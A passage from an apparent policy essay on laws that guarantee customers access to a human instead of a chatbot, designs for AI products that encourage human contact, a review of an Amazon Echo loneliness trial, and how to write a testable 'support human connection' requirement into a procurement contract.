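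Both laws protect people's ability to solve a problem, and any social benefit is a by-product, probably a small one. The directive is meant to ensure that customers understand how a contract will affect their finances. The Spanish law defines customer service as dealing with queries, complaints and faults. A lonely widower who rings about his electricity bill may enjoy the conversation, but he is entitled to it only because he is ringing about the bill.

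Other rules also aim to preserve human contact. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that under EU consumer law a chatbot cannot be a trader's only contact channel. DutchNews reported that two Dutch regulators said in October 2025 that companies must always let customers choose to reach a real employee. California requires food delivery platforms to let customers contact a "natural person", according to the California Legislature. A bill described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) would extend a similar requirement to private businesses with revenue above $500 million.

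The demand for such laws comes mostly from frustration. In a survey for the European Commission, 44% of consumers said they had struggled to resolve a problem because they could reach only a chatbot, although the law firm Freshfields cautions that the survey data are often of limited quality. Frustrated customers want an answer and might be just as happy with a better chatbot as with a person, but a better chatbot would not satisfy people who miss talking to a clerk.

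### Products that connect people

A company could obey all of these laws with a product that never brings friends together. Designers can do more than the laws require in several ways.

A product can suggest a person who could help. An office assistant that answers a question about a spreadsheet could add that a colleague built a similar one last month. This would restore an occasion for contact that the assistant had removed, and it would reach people who use software only for tasks. The office workers Chow and colleagues studied were more willing to ask for help when coworkers could see their exchanges with the AI, so sharing those exchanges may also encourage contact.

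Software can also help someone get in touch. A man who hasn't written to his brother for three years may need only an opening line. People who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI in an experiment were then more likely to have it, which suggests that such help can work. But if the software writes the whole letter, the brother may wonder how much of it to believe.

A third option is to introduce users to each other. In the Canadian trial, a fellow student relieved loneliness better than the chatbot Sam, which suggests that an app could do more good by finding its user someone to talk to than by acting as a companion itself. But those students had met first, and an app that pairs strangers would have to deal with fraud and harassment.

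Finally, a device can make it easier to call people the user already knows. *Smart Speaker–Based Applications to Support Social Connectedness in Older Adult Residents*, a design study, describes an imagined user named George, an 85-year-old widower whose children visit at weekends. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa reads him a novel and asks what he thinks will happen next. Here Alexa substitutes for a person he could discuss the book with, but with a small change it could offer to call a daughter who has read it.

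### Amazon Echo and people living alone

Jones, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Loneliness and Improving Social Support among Older Adults*, tested Amazon Echo devices, which run Alexa, with 34 people aged 50 to 98 (average 77) who lived alone in American independent living facilities. Eighteen had a speaker with sound only, and sixteen had one with a screen for video. For twelve weeks, participants were to spend at least half an hour a day on a set routine that included calls to people they already knew, but also jokes, riddles, music, meditation and saying good morning to Alexa.

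Average loneliness fell from 1.85 to 1.65 on a scale from 1 to 4, equivalent to a fall from 37 to 33 on the UCLA scale. The video group improved more, and the differences between the groups were larger than chance would normally produce:

| Median change over twelve weeks | Video | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Feeling supported by others (1–7) | +0.76 | +0.25 |

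Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a participant, Richard, who video-called a niece he had not seen for a long time and found her at work on her combine harvester. A voice call would also have reached her, but he would not have seen her face or the fields.

The trial cannot show that such calls made the difference. Everyone received a device, so the overall improvement could have come from the researchers' attention or from the easing of pandemic restrictions shortly before. The researchers gave everyone in the same facility the same type of device, so a livelier facility could explain part of the advantage of video. With only 34 people in the trial, one or two such facilities would greatly affect the result. The published figures are also inconsistent. The averages before and after imply that support rose by 0.21 points, but the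 paper elsewhere gives the average change as 0.46, and the two should match if they cover the same 34 people.

Calls were also only one part of the routine, and music was the most common activity. An earlier study of people over 75, *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults*, found that loneliness fell as participants came to treat the Echo as a person. The device may therefore have comforted people as a companion, a telephone or both. A better trial would give everyone the same video device and randomly switch calling on or off.

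Similar doubts apply to chatbots that steer users towards people, since tests such as INTIMA grade only the chatbot's replies.

### Costs, rejection and unsafe families

Companies often buy chatbots because keeping people available costs money. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replies that chatbots shift part of the burden to customers, who lose time on problems that a person could resolve in five minutes. Suppose 100,000 customers a year each spend twenty minutes with a chatbot on such a problem. The company saves about 8,300 hours of staff time, but its customers spend 25,000 more hours than they would have with a person. In that case the law would save customers more time than it would require from staff, though the company would pay for the staff time.

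The strictness of a time limit affects whether businesses can meet it. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objects to a version of the bill that gave businesses five minutes to connect each customer. After a power cut, thousands of people may ring at once, and no electricity company can keep enough staff on hand to answer them all in time. Spain's 95% target is more workable because it allows for some delays.

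Human contact in care homes is far more expensive to provide. Giving each of 60 residents an hour of company a day takes 60 hours of staff time, or about eight shifts. A right to human contact there would therefore have little effect unless governments or residents paid for those shifts.

Referring users to other people can also hurt them. If a woman tells a chatbot at two in the morning that nobody likes her, and it replies that she should talk to a friend, she may feel rejected by the software too. The chatbot could first respond to what she said, then suggest ringing someone later, without ending the conversation. Developers could randomly vary when the chatbot makes this suggestion, then ask users whether they felt dismissed and whether they had contacted anyone.

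Some users are in danger from the people closest to them. A product should not tell a girl whose father hits her to talk things over at home. It should ask users whom they trust, let them rule people out, and not contact anyone without their agreement. That last rule conflicts with Adam's Law in California, which requires notice to a parent if self-harm seems imminent. Such a notice could save a child's life, but it could also go to the person the child fears. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting a trained person decide which adult to tell.

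Companies may also use the language of human contact without providing any. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* describes a customer in a dispute over $125 who accepted a chatbot's offer of a human four times and never got one. SpaceDaily reports that the Dutch regulators found that dissatisfied customers often reach a second chatbot instead of a person. A companion app could do the same by ending every message with advice to "reach out to loved ones". Requirements should therefore specify an outcome, such as a conversation with a person, rather than wording for the software to use.

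### Making "support human connection" testable

Suppose a city council plans to lend video speakers to tenants over 65 who live alone, and its contract says that the product must "support human connection". The supplier could claim to meet this by adding a call button that nobody presses. To make the requirement testable, the council has to settle several points in advance:

| Question | Requirement |
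|---|---|
| Who should benefit? | Tenants over 65 who live alone and want a device |
| What should the product do? | Call a person the tenant has chosen at a single request, and suggest a call once a week |
| Compared with what? | The same device without calls or suggestions |
| What counts as contact? | Any conversation of five minutes or more with another person, in person or remotely |
| When? | During one week, six months after delivery |
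| What is a pass? | More conversations than in the comparison group, by a margin that rules out no gain |
| What must not happen? | A loss of more than one visit a month |
| What if it fails? | The council withholds the final payment until a redesigned version passes |

The measure also counts conversations that do not go through the device. If a tenant starts making three video calls a week but gives up two ordinary phone calls, she has gained one conversation, though the supplier's records would show a gain of three.

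With 400 tenants in each group, and a standard deviation of five conversations a week, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × 5 × √(2 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.7 conversations a week

A measured gain of one conversation would pass because the plausible range would run from 0.3 to 1.7, but half a conversation would fail because the true effect could be zero. The council would need to recruit more than 800 tenants to allow for dropout.

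The speaker must never suggest a person whom the tenant has ruled out, and the supplier can check this before anyone receives a device. If the speaker makes no such mistake in 1,000 varied test conversations, the true error rate in similar conversations is probably below 0.3%, using the rule of thumb of three divided by the number of tests.

The limit on lost visits guards against video calls replacing visits. The limit is one visit a month, or about 0.23 a week, and the measured fall plus its margin of error must stay below it. If the standard deviation is one visit a week, the margin is about 0.14, so a measured fall of 0.05 would pass and a fall of 0.15 would not. A device could therefore add two video calls a week and still fail. The council might accept that exchange for tenants whose children live abroad, but it should write the exception into the contract before the trial starts.
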